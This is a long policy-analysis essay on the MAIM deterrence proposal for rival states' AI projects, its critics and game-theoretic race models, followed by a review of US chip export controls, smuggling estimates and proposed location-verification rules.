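| What retaliation does | Deters the first strike | Deters the sabotage, and so weakens the threat |

The last row matters most. MAD keeps the peace because the victim of an attack can hit back, but under MAIM the victim is the state that was racing, so its ability to hit back deters the sabotage meant to stop it. This is the main objection Wildeford and Delaney raise in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*. They read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as allowing a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. China's leaders might therefore prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war.

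Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work, including clear attribution and a retaliatory strike that is almost certain to succeed, and find that most are absent or doubtful in MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja call this the wrong standard. They say MAIM relies on preemption, like American action against Iran's nuclear programme, so a state can disrupt a project without waiting to be attacked. They also say MAIM does not need attribution, because the risk of sabotage can deter a state no matter who carries it out.

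MAIM need not copy MAD, but the difference makes the comparison much less reassuring. Nobody carried out the threats behind MAD, whereas the Iranian precedent involved actual disruption, against a country without nuclear weapons. Mazarr thinks MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War, which depended on neither side being able to strike first and get away with it.

### When an attack pays

Some invented numbers show why so much depends on what a state can see. Suppose it attacks a rival's project when:

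*s* × *p* × *L* > *C*

Here *s* is the chance that the attack works, *p* is the chance that the project would otherwise end in disaster for the attacker, *L* is the loss in that disaster and *C* is the expected loss from retaliation. If *s* is 0.5, *L* is 100 and *C* is 20, the state attacks when *p* is above 20 ÷ (0.5 × 100), or 0.4.

Suppose a dangerous project has a *p* of 0.6 and a harmless one has a *p* of 0.1. The attacker has to act on its own estimate.

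| Project | True *p* | Estimated *p* | *s* × *p* × *L*, as estimated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, read correctly | 0.6 | 0.6 | 30 | Attack |
| Dangerous, underestimated | 0.6 | 0.3 | 15 | No attack, so deterrence fails |
| Harmless, read correctly | 0.1 | 0.1 | 5 | No attack |
| Harmless, overestimated | 0.1 | 0.5 | 25 | Needless attack |

In the second row, deterrence can fail before the project starts, because a builder that expects its rival to underestimate the danger has no reason to hold back.

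A cautious state that allows for its own mistakes may never find an attack justified, which would make its threat empty. Suppose one project in ten is dangerous, and intelligence officers misjudge dangerous and harmless projects alike a fifth of the time. Among 100 projects, they raise 8 correct alarms and 18 false ones. A project that sets off an alarm therefore has only a 31% chance of being dangerous, and the average *p* after an alarm is about 0.25. That is below the threshold of 0.4, so the cautious state never attacks. A state that attacks after every alarm hits more than two harmless projects for each dangerous one. With these figures, an alarm would justify an attack only if the officers were wrong less than about 7% of the time.

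The builder can also raise the threshold. If it fortifies its data centres and halves *s*, or promises fiercer retaliation and doubles *C*, the threshold rises from 0.4 to 0.8 and even the dangerous project is safe from attack. But a government that sees defeat as the end of the nation might put *L* at 1,000, which lowers the threshold to 0.04. It would then attack the harmless project even after assessing it correctly. The more seriously leaders take the paper's first premise, the less evidence they need before they strike, unless they fear retaliation just as much.

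The formula leaves out the option of waiting for better intelligence. Waiting is valuable if AI progress is slow but dangerous if progress is fast.

### A race with no second strike

Even with perfect information, the fear of a catastrophe may not restrain the racers. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, a paper first released in December 2025 and revised the following May, models two states racing to deploy AGI. The first to deploy wins nearly everything, but if its AI is unsafe, both states suffer. *V* is the value of AGI, *I* the cost of deploying it, π the chance that it is safe and *D* the cost of a catastrophe to each state. If the winner takes all, the expected payoffs are:

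Leader: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

Follower: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Leading is better whenever *V* is greater than *I* ÷ π, however large the catastrophe.

Suppose *I* is 10, π is 0.5 and *D* is 100. Leading is better than following once *V* passes 20, but the leader can expect to gain from deployment only if *V* is above (10 + 50) ÷ 0.5, or 120. When *V* is between 20 and 120, a state rushes to deploy an AI that it expects to leave it worse off, because following would be worse still. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If *D* rises to 1,000, the upper end moves to 1,020 and the lower end stays at 20, so a worse catastrophe widens the region.

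Nuclear deterrence avoids this problem. A state that refrains from a first strike survives if its second strike is credible. It then loses roughly nothing by waiting, and the catastrophe term no longer cancels out, so a more destructive war makes a first strike less attractive. In Tan's AGI race, the loser has no second strike, and waiting does not protect it from an accident by the winner.

The result depends heavily on the assumption, built into the follower's payoff, that the other side has deployed. If a state could stop its rival, or if both could wait while safety research continued, the choice would be between more danger and less, and *D* would affect it again. Tan's players can only deploy or wait, so the model describes the race that MAIM is supposed to interrupt but cannot show whether sabotage would interrupt it.

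Other models have more hopeful results. Tan cites one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which states choose whether to cooperate before the race begins, and mutual restraint is stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of being first. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, also finds that cumulative shared risks, such as misuse and misalignment, could create conditions for cooperation. The results differ mainly because the models are built on different assumptions about whether states can still coordinate their choices.

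Tan's analysis of monitoring matters for MAIM because MAIM relies on inspection. If inspectors confirm that a rival is years away, the leader has time to work on safety. If they find that the rival has nearly finished, the state that is behind may rush out an unsafe system of its own. Tan's remedy is for the two countries to share AGI's value. With the numbers above, the follower would need about 45% of it before the leader would wait as long as is best when both countries' losses are counted. It is hard to see who could make a state with a decisive lead give up that much.

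### What a rival can see

Jason Ross Arnold thinks states will struggle to judge one another's progress. His commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, appeared in AI Frontiers in August 2025, a month before Hendrycks and Khoja's reply. Governments can most easily track compute, chips and data centres, but better algorithms can matter as much. DeepSeek's surprise model needed far less infrastructure than its American counterparts. Officials who counted only chips could miss a similar advance. They could also see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence.

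Speed makes both errors more likely, because analysts might not understand a breakthrough until it was over. At least a dozen American labs work on frontier models, some of them at several sites, and Chinese labs are probably harder to infiltrate. Spying can also cause a crisis, since a state can use the same access to monitor a project or to copy it. A state that fears sabotage has a reason to spread false evidence that it is behind. Arnold's worst case is a spiral in which each side plans to attack because it thinks the other is about to.

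Hendrycks and Khoja agree that poor visibility raises the odds of conflict, but say this is true of any race to superintelligence. They also say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to intervene, and that MAIM's inspections would improve visibility.

The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. The suspicion would exist without MAIM, but a declared policy of sabotage changes how officials respond to an ambiguous report. They could otherwise keep watching, but under the policy they may worry that hesitating will make their next threat look like a bluff. Inspections would help a great deal, but both governments would first have to agree to let inspectors in.

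### Where to draw the line

*Refining MAIM*, an April 2025 MIRI essay that gives David Abecassis's own views and not the institute's, criticises MAIM but not threats as such. It opens with Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2023 call for an international moratorium whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Abecassis takes seven conditions from the study of deterrence. It must be impossible to reach the forbidden outcome without crossing a red line, and others must be able to monitor that line and state it clearly. The side making the threat must be able and willing to carry it out. The punishment must outweigh the gain, and the other side must respond to incentives.

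Abecassis thinks MAIM is weakest on red lines. Hendrycks has proposed drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research, which is about the last moment anyone could intervene. A state could also approach that line in small steps, none of which would clearly justify an attack, a tactic known as salami slicing. An earlier line is hard to define, because a model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too. Even developers cannot reliably predict a new model's abilities, which can grow after training ends.

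Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's proposal is also circular. They want states to win the right to inspect by threatening to attack, but a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it needs inspectors to detect. Abecassis sees one solution, which is to threaten something unrelated to dangerous AI, but that comes close to blackmail.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence can work without precise lines. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested exactly where that threshold lies. They concede that a line as vague as "AGI" would be useless. But they expect talks to make a rough line more precise over time, and if talks fail, a rival would learn from a limited attack that it had gone too far.

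The comparison with cyberattacks is weaker than it looks. If hackers blacked out half the United States, everyone would know something intolerable had happened, wherever the exact threshold was. But nobody outside a lab would notice the day its AI systems went from doing most of the research to doing all of it.

Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or the concentration of compute in data centres, both of which inspectors can count. In the worked example, this would replace a guess about *p* with something they could check. But the rule would catch harmless projects too and delay some of AI's benefits. It would also change the threat's purpose from managing the development of advanced AI to preventing it, which is close to the Halt that Barnett and Scher favour. Hendrycks and Khoja say that if recursion proves too late a line, better verification could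 support earlier ones with wider safety margins.

### Whether sabotage would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage would stop a determined country, which could rebuild its data centres, move the work elsewhere or spread training across many sites. Abecassis points out that developers whose training run is damaged can go back to an earlier version of the model. Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop exercises that Abecassis has seen, America and China often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both kept making progress, but more slowly. These were only games, and there were few of them, but they are some of the only evidence on how such a contest might go.

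A delay may not be enough to deter anyone. Suppose a country values superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10. If sabotage stops the project half the time, the country's expected gain from trying is still 0.5 × 100 − 10, or 40. Sabotage would have to succeed more than 90% of the time to make the attempt not worthwhile. Within days of the paper's release, RAND's Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued similarly in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* that a country that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is destroyed, so it may as well try.

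Abecassis concludes that the threat would have to include punishment, meaning harm beyond the AI project. Strategists often consider punishment more escalatory than denial, which only makes the forbidden action likely to fail. MAIM's most severe step, wider hostilities, is a form of punishment.

Hendrycks and Khoja think the critics overestimate how well states could defend their AI projects against sabotage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars and give off so much heat that they are hard to put underground. Powerful states could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Protecting the data centres and the chip supply would take a long time and use up money that a racing country needs for research. Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that sabotage can be useful without stopping a project, because it can slow a rival, steer it away from the riskiest methods and reveal its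 intentions. If the rival fortifies itself and carries on, other states will know that it is hostile and can consider "sober next steps".

They do not say what those steps would be. By then the less escalatory measures would have failed, so the choice would probably be between accepting the project and escalating towards war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe the same danger. If frontier projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, deterrence would depend only on the threat of missile strikes, which they consider dangerously unstable.

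For now, Hendrycks and Khoja's claims about hardware are better supported than their claims about politics. Compute is concentrated in places that a great power could damage. It is less clear whether it could damage enough of them, and Mazarr believes that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

### Stability and preventive war

The RAND critics Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr worried even more about how MAIM would affect a crisis. They expected each side to study the other's AI "with an intensity verging on paranoia", because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, and they warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They also called the threat of sabotage unilateral and coercive.

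Hendrycks and Khoja regard a state's bid for domination as the coercive act and sabotage against it as self-defence. They compare critics who find the idea extreme to someone hearing about mutual assured destruction in 1930. They also argue that a managed escalation ladder is safer than leaving frightened states to improvise. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

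This last argument is their strongest, because it does not require MAIM to be safe, only safer than an unmanaged race. But it assumes that states would be tempted to attack anyway. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, examines that assumption by setting out the variables that make preventive war more or less likely. The newsletter Import AI summarized the study's answer as that the race could make war more likely if people believe in powerful AI. It also pointed out that experts who convince leaders that AI will transform the balance of power may make those leaders more willing to attack, while leaders whom nobody warns will be unprepared. Advocates of MAIM face this problem because their deterrent works only if governments take superintelligence seriously.

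### Resilience instead of threats

In 2026 researchers at RAND moved from criticism to making their own proposals. Under Mazarr's, called Resilient Equilibrium, the United States and China would each promise not to attack the other's AI projects, and the United States would invest in intelligence and keep pace in AI. Above all, the United States would make itself harder to hurt by hiding, dispersing and defending its AI infrastructure, strengthening its cybersecurity and preparing society for disruption. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), published in April, also calls for a more resilient AI industry, along with the means to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled weapons. It states that its strategy is not designed to win the race or to slow it down.

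These plans recommend the opposite of MAIM on protecting data centres. Mazarr would fortify them so that nobody is tempted to strike first, whereas Hendrycks and Khoja fear that a secretive and heavily fortified race would cause panic. Much of the disagreement is about how suddenly superintelligence will arrive. Mazarr expects it to emerge through many small steps, unevenly across different fields, so that neither country faces a single moment of defeat. Fortified data centres would then be fairly harmless. But if AI research automates itself and one country pulls far ahead within months, the same fortifications would protect a bid for domination, and a promise not to attack would be very hard to keep. The RAND plans are safer if the transition is slow, but they offer less to a country that is about to lose a fast race.

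Delaney tries to put odds on MAIM, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If so, he gives a 60% chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months, and if that happens, a 60% chance that Washington will back down:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 ≈ 0.25

These probabilities are one researcher's judgements. Adding ten percentage points to each raises their product to 39%, and subtracting ten lowers it to 15%. Even at 39%, the regime would be far less likely than Hendrycks and Schmidt suggest, since they expect it to be the default.

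The 25% is also only the chance that MAIM slows AI down, whether through a peaceful settlement or after a frightening series of attacks. Delaney treats whether anyone should want this as a separate question. He thinks people who consider nuclear war the worst outcome should avoid escalation above all, while those who believe nobody can make superintelligence safe without a long pause might accept some risk of war to get one. He recommends research on verification to both groups, since any agreement to pause or limit AI would need it.

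## Denying rivals advanced chips through export controls

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that powerful states could cut off a racing country's supply of the best chips. The United States has been trying to do that to China since 2022, without waiting for a crisis, through export controls, which legally restrict selling or transferring a technology abroad. Chip controls have four years of results to examine, while nobody has yet tried a national superintelligence project or a declared threat of sabotage.

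### Why a few countries can withhold chips

The best AI chips come from a chain of companies that have hardly any substitutes. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them, and TSMC makes them in Taiwan. TSMC needs lithography machines, which print billions of tiny features on silicon, and the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced ones. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* points out that TSMC's dependence on equipment from the United States and its allies puts it within America's sphere of influence.

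The United States uses this dependence through the foreign direct product rule, which applies American export controls to goods that foreign companies make with American technology. TSMC therefore needs the US government's permission to make certain chips for a Chinese customer, even if the chips never pass through the United States. Bradford, Li and Waxman, in *How Domestic Institutions Shape the Global Tech War*, describe the October 2022 rules as covering American-made chip equipment anywhere in the world.

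In the long run, export controls on chipmaking machines matter more than controls on chips, because blocking the sale of a machine denies China every chip that machine would have made.

### The threshold and the licence

Companies and customs officers need a number to tell them which chips the rules cover. The main one is total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is:

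2,000 × 8 = 16,000

The main threshold for data centre chips is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. The H100 is far above it. The H20, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market, has a TPP of about 2,400.

A chip above the threshold needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls. BIS can grant the licence, refuse it or attach conditions. A president can therefore reverse the policy without changing the threshold, by having BIS approve applications it used to refuse.

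Chip designers can also build chips that fall just under any threshold. The 2022 rule covered only chips that exceeded both a performance threshold and a threshold for how fast they exchange data with one another, so Nvidia slowed that connection and sold China the A800 and H800. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap—but America's Real Advantage Lies Elsewhere* (2025) calls this a specification error and says these chips made the rise of DeepSeek possible. The H20 exposed a different weakness, because it is poor for training but good for inference (running a finished model), and TPP does not capture that difference.

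### What less compute does to a rival

RAND's commentary says America has roughly ten times China's total compute, but its own chart shows shares of 77% and 12% of the world total, a ratio of about six. Despite this gap, RAND expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025. A country that is short of compute can still concentrate what it has on one project.

Suppose the United States has 100 units of compute, China has 10, and training a frontier model takes 4. Both can train one, but China then has only 6 units left for experiments and serving customers, while the United States has 96, 16 times as much. China's best model might be just as good, but far fewer people and companies could use it, and fewer Chinese labs could compete to build the next one.

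RAND expects export controls to matter more as training clusters grow, partly because Chinese chips are weaker. Matching a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia B200s might take 300,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910Cs, and the larger cluster would use more energy and be harder to engineer. If the next generation of models takes 40 units of computing power to train and China has fewer, China cannot train one.

### Three aims

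Supporters of controls tend to run together three aims that can conflict.

American officials said the October 2022 rules were intended to cut off the chips behind China's military modernisation and surveillance. But weapons rarely need the newest chips. Bradford and colleagues note that the latest American stealth fighter still uses a twenty-year-old type of chip, far less advanced than those in a new iPhone. Denying China the best chips would do little to the missiles it already builds, so the military case for the controls depends on how much advanced AI will change warfare. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* objects that the companies building China's best models are civilian, with few or no military links. But an army can use a model that a civilian company trained, which weakens this objection.

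American companies disagree about how to keep a commercial lead. AI labs gain if their Chinese competitors lack chips, while chipmakers gain by selling to those competitors. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* argues that the country with the largest ecosystem of developers and software will win, which is a reason to spread American technology widely.

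The third aim is to buy time for safety. The Cairo Review traces the idea of controlling AI through compute to researchers who worried about misuse by anyone, and says the focus narrowed to China in about 2021 and 2022. How much time a compute gap buys depends on how fast AI gets cheaper. If a rival has 1/*k* of the leader's compute, and the compute needed to match a given model falls by a factor of *f* each year, the rival catches up with today's model after:

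log *k* ÷ log *f* years

If a country has ten times its rival's compute, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls threefold each year, its lead lasts about 2.1 years. Doubling the gap to twentyfold adds only about eight months. If the yearly fall is tenfold, the lead from the original gap lasts one year. These figures are only illustrative, and they assume that both countries devote the same share of their compute to the project. A rival that devotes a larger share catches up sooner.

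*The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND study, similarly argues that any attempt to keep dangerous AI from untrustworthy actors may eventually require more enforcement than governments can sustain, because more actors find a capability worth acquiring as its cost falls. Controls can delay the spread of a capability, but the delay helps safety only if the leading country uses the extra time to work on safety.

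Someone worried about China's army might approve a shipment of H20 chips to a Chinese company that runs a shopping assistant, provided inspectors could check how the company used them. Someone who wanted market share for American companies would encourage the shipment. Someone who wanted time for safety work would probably object, because the same chips could run automated AI research.

### From the first rules to the diffusion rule

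The first Trump administration moved to keep ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China in 2018 and blacklisted Huawei in 2019. The Biden administration added general chip controls in October 2022, tightened them a year later, and extended them in December 2024 to high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. RAND says industry had leaked the memory restrictions in July, which gave Chinese firms time to stockpile a supply for several years.

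In January 2025, just before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which sorted the world's countries into three tiers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). Close allies and key suppliers could import unlimited chips. Most countries faced limits on total computing power, with exceptions for chips in secure, trusted facilities. Adversaries such as China remained effectively cut off. The rule also put controls on the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced models.

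Heim (2025), in RAND's *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, described the framework as an attempt to use compute as leverage, so that AI could spread abroad while the United States and its partners kept their lead and managed security risks. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* described the limits on chip exports to middle-tier countries as an admission that officials could not police every shipment. The limits would leave fewer spare chips in the world, so fewer would reach China.

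A week after the rule came out, DeepSeek released its R1 model. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes American policymakers as going within days from extreme confidence to growing self-doubt. Many partner governments and companies also disliked the limits, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. But BIS left the text in its regulations for another 18 months, so companies could not be sure which parts still applied.

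### Reversals on sales to China

In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20 too. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth. In July the administration reversed the decision, after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, personally lobbied the president. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) recounts how Chinese officials then took offence when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said on television that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted" to American technology. The officials told developers not to buy H20s, and a few weeks later China's internet regulator banned purchases of Nvidia chips altogether.

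In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China. The H200 has more than six times the total processing performance of the H20, so this was a much bigger concession than allowing H20 sales. In June 2026 a licence letter to Anthropic applied export law to AI models instead of chips.

Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China, drew attention back to chips in the autumn. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia had counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Huang resigned in November over his ties to a former Megaspeed executive, but later returned to the job.

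On 16 November the administration published a rule on remote access. Until then, a Chinese company could generally rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that it could not legally import. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the changes, which took effect on 19 November:

- Exporters need a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Significant means more than 12 million TPP in total.
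- Data centres that already provide that much have 90 days to get a licence.
- Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences, with an exception for many American-owned buyers.
- The diffusion rule is formally gone, apart from a few provisions.

Twelve million TPP is about 750 H100s, while a frontier cluster can have several hundred thousand chips. An operator cannot avoid the limit by splitting a customer's work between sites, because BIS counts linked data centres as one.

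Congress wants to go further. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a House-passed bill on remote access and Senate proposals to track chips after export, make allies such as the Netherlands and Japan match American limits on chipmaking equipment, and let Congress review chip licences. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support on 3 December for including a set of chip bills in the annual defence bill.

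The same day, Huang told Scott's committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). It was the first time he had acknowledged that advanced Nvidia chips were being smuggled to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them, and that no company could stop smuggling alone.

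### How many chips get through

Estimates of chip smuggling have risen steeply. In October 2023 CNAS guessed that smugglers would bring hundreds of controlled chips into China that year, or perhaps a few thousand. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the median estimate for 2024 at about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. On that estimate, smuggled chips would have supplied about 10% of the training compute China acquired that year.

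Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It also reports an estimate by Aqib Zakaria of ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology. The medians, in H100-equivalents, are:

| Estimate | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 103,000 | – | – |
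| ChinaTalk | – | 312,000 | 452,000 |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 663,000 |

The estimates are not independent, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure, and Epoch AI based part of its model on CNAS's.

Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many chips were smuggled into China. The first drew on indictments and news reports about chips leaving legitimate supply chains, and gave a median of 530,000. The second estimated how many dealers in China sold smuggled chips and how many each sold, and gave a median of 700,000.

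The biggest unknown is how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 130,000 H100-equivalents from the known cases reached China. If investigators and journalists find a quarter of all smuggling, which is about Epoch AI's median guess, the true total is 520,000. If they find a tenth, it is 1.3 million, and if they find 80%, it is about 160,000. Epoch AI partly based its guess on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may not be a close guide to chip smuggling.

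TSMC's production for Huawei may have been a larger leak than smuggling. RAND says TSMC failed to carry out basic checks and made about 3 million chip dies for Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. Together, the dies provide about as much computing power as a million H100s.

### Catching smugglers

The smugglers often use simple methods. CNAS describes shell companies and shipments labelled as tea or toys. In 2025 testimony to a House committee, Gregory Allen of CSIS cited a report that smugglers who learned of a coming inspection copied the serial numbers of servers they had already sent to China and put those numbers on other machines.

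BIS has little money to stop chip smugglers. CNAS calculated that smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than double the bureau's yearly budget for enforcing export controls. It asked Congress to raise the bureau's total budget from $191 million to $313 million, and to pay whistleblowers a share of the fines that result from their tips. CNAS also wanted exporters to notify BIS of each sale or transfer of controlled chips. CSIS's *Mapping the Chip Smuggling Pipeline and Improving Export Control Compliance* proposed certifying distributors, requiring approved shipping companies and replacing paper documents with digital waybills.

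The most ambitious proposal is to check chips' locations remotely. A trusted server sends the chip a message, and the chip replies using a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the reply time limits how far away the chip can be. If a server in Singapore gets a reply within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres in total, so the chip is within 400 kilometres and can't be in mainland China. A slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away, because network congestion can also cause delays.

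The Chip Security Act, one of the bills that may be added to the defence bill, would require such a mechanism. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Nvidia representatives privately told Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, that the company could do it, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster says they never put this in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

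The bill may be weaker than its name suggests, because the Commerce Department could settle for inspections or companies' own assurances instead of requiring location signals. The blogger Laiba Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the version a House committee passed in March calls for "periodic" inspections, which need not be random or unannounced. That matters because inspectors can be deceived, as the copied serial numbers show. Commerce would also have a year to impose the requirement, which would apply to chips as they were exported or transferred and so would do little about those already in China. Location checks would also fail to detect renting, since a chip in Malaysia would pass no matter who was using it.

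### The case against controls

The simplest objection to export controls is that companies lose business. The Cairo Review puts the cost of disruption to chip and equipment companies at hundreds of billions of dollars and expects their research budgets to suffer for a decade. The American Action Forum, a Washington think tank, adds that foreign companies can fill the gap when American rules are stricter than those of other countries. But Nvidia probably made up at least some of its lost sales by selling to other buyers. Four American companies alone were spending $320 billion in 2025, largely on AI infrastructure.

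Critics also argue that controls push China to make its own chips. Brookings says China wants to localise nearly every major part of the supply chain, and Chinese companies have more reason to buy from Huawei if they cannot rely on Nvidia. But the Chinese state was already spending heavily on chips in 2014, long before the controls, and when Washington offered H20s again in 2025, Beijing told companies not to buy them. This suggests that selling chips would not make China give up on self-sufficiency, though it might reduce the demand that pays for Huawei's progress.

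Supporters' best reply is that China's progress in making its own advanced chips has been slow so far. CNAS counted 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public, and only two were trained on Chinese chips. RAND thought Huawei's best chips were about four years behind the American state of the art, and the Taiwanese company TSMC had made many of those Huawei chips.

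The objection that chip controls could lead to escalation is harder to answer. China has restricted exports of rare earths and other critical minerals, on which American carmakers and weapons makers depend. It announced broad new limits in October 2025, after Washington had relaxed the H20 ban, so concessions on chips do not guarantee restraint. Foreign Affairs' *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* warns that a cornered China may look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait. In a scenario in the Cairo Review, Beijing acts against Taiwan because it believes American labs are close to AGI using chips made there. Nobody has shown that chip controls have made an attack more likely, but an attack could do so much damage that even a small increase in the risk could outweigh the controls' benefits.

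The Cairo Review also argues that controls have blocked cooperation on AI safety, and that no global safeguards can work without China. This is a particular problem for people who support controls to buy time for safety, because they would gain months but make an agreement with China harder to reach.

### Whether controls have slowed China

If export controls were meant to keep China's best models far behind, the results are poor. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) says the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from 12–14 months to two or three while the controls tightened. Graylin and Rosenwasser conclude in Lawfare that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

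The economics blog Noahpinion argues that American models are still better, despite strong Chinese releases in 2026 such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM-5.3. GLM-5.3 beat Anthropic's Mythos on one measure of hacking ability. Noahpinion's view would be consistent with an American lead of only two or three months.

A shrinking gap does not show that the controls had no effect, because nobody knows how good Chinese models would have been with unlimited chips. Nvidia sold the H800 to China legally until the October 2023 rules, and RAND thinks DeepSeek benefited from that mistake. If so, DeepSeek's success is weak evidence about what tighter rules would have done. Phenomenal World leaves out this possibility when it presents DeepSeek as a dilemma for supporters of the controls. It argues that either DeepSeek did without restricted chips, in which case they are unnecessary, or it obtained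 them illegally, in which case the ban failed.

The evidence on how much compute China has is more favourable to the controls. The 660,000 H100-equivalents that Epoch AI estimates were smuggled made up about 3% of the world's AI compute and a third of China's. That implies a world total of about 22 million and a Chinese total of about 2 million, or 9%. Without smuggling, China would have had about 1.3 million, or 6%. So smuggling increased China's compute by roughly half but left it with a small share. Some of the gap would exist without the controls, because American companies have spent far more on AI.

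Brookings reports that Chinese labs focus on efficiency and on getting more out of limited hardware, partly because large-scale compute and capital are hard to obtain.

The controls have therefore probably limited how much AI China can run more than how good its best model is. That helps people who want America to have the larger AI economy much more than it helps those who hoped the controls would give them years to make superintelligence safe.

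### Who wanted to sell

People who all said they wanted America to win disagreed over chip sales. When the H20 ban ended in 2025, a group of security experts and former officials from Trump's first administration wrote to Lutnick, calling the decision "a strategic misstep". Anthropic also wanted strict controls. CNAS published a piece arguing that chips should be rented to China rather than sold, because outright sales reduced America's lead for little benefit.

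Lutnick, Huang and David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, were on the other side. Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, agreed that the most advanced chips should face controls but stressed the opportunity to spread American technology abroad. Phenomenal World describes this as a split between national security experts and Silicon Valley business leaders.

That is broadly right for 2025, but there are exceptions. Eric Schmidt, whose commission had urged the United States to stay two generations ahead of China in chips, warned in 2022 against separating from China so far that it harmed American interests. The Cairo Review, a hostile source, says he has since more or less admitted that the controls failed. In July 2025 CNAS itself published a report that preferred "AI diplomacy" to containing compute.

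By late 2026 politicians had moved towards restriction. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats, including Chuck Schumer and Elizabeth Warren, pressed Trump on his dealings with China while he was meeting Xi Jinping in September. At the December hearing Scott said that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut". Warren accused Huang of risking the country's security for profit (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026).

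The administration remained divided. In November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Commerce and the Justice Department replied that Commerce had begun investigating the company in 2024. When BIS (2026) announced the remote-access rule, it said, unusually, that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule. Trump suggested that Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, and said he understood both sides.

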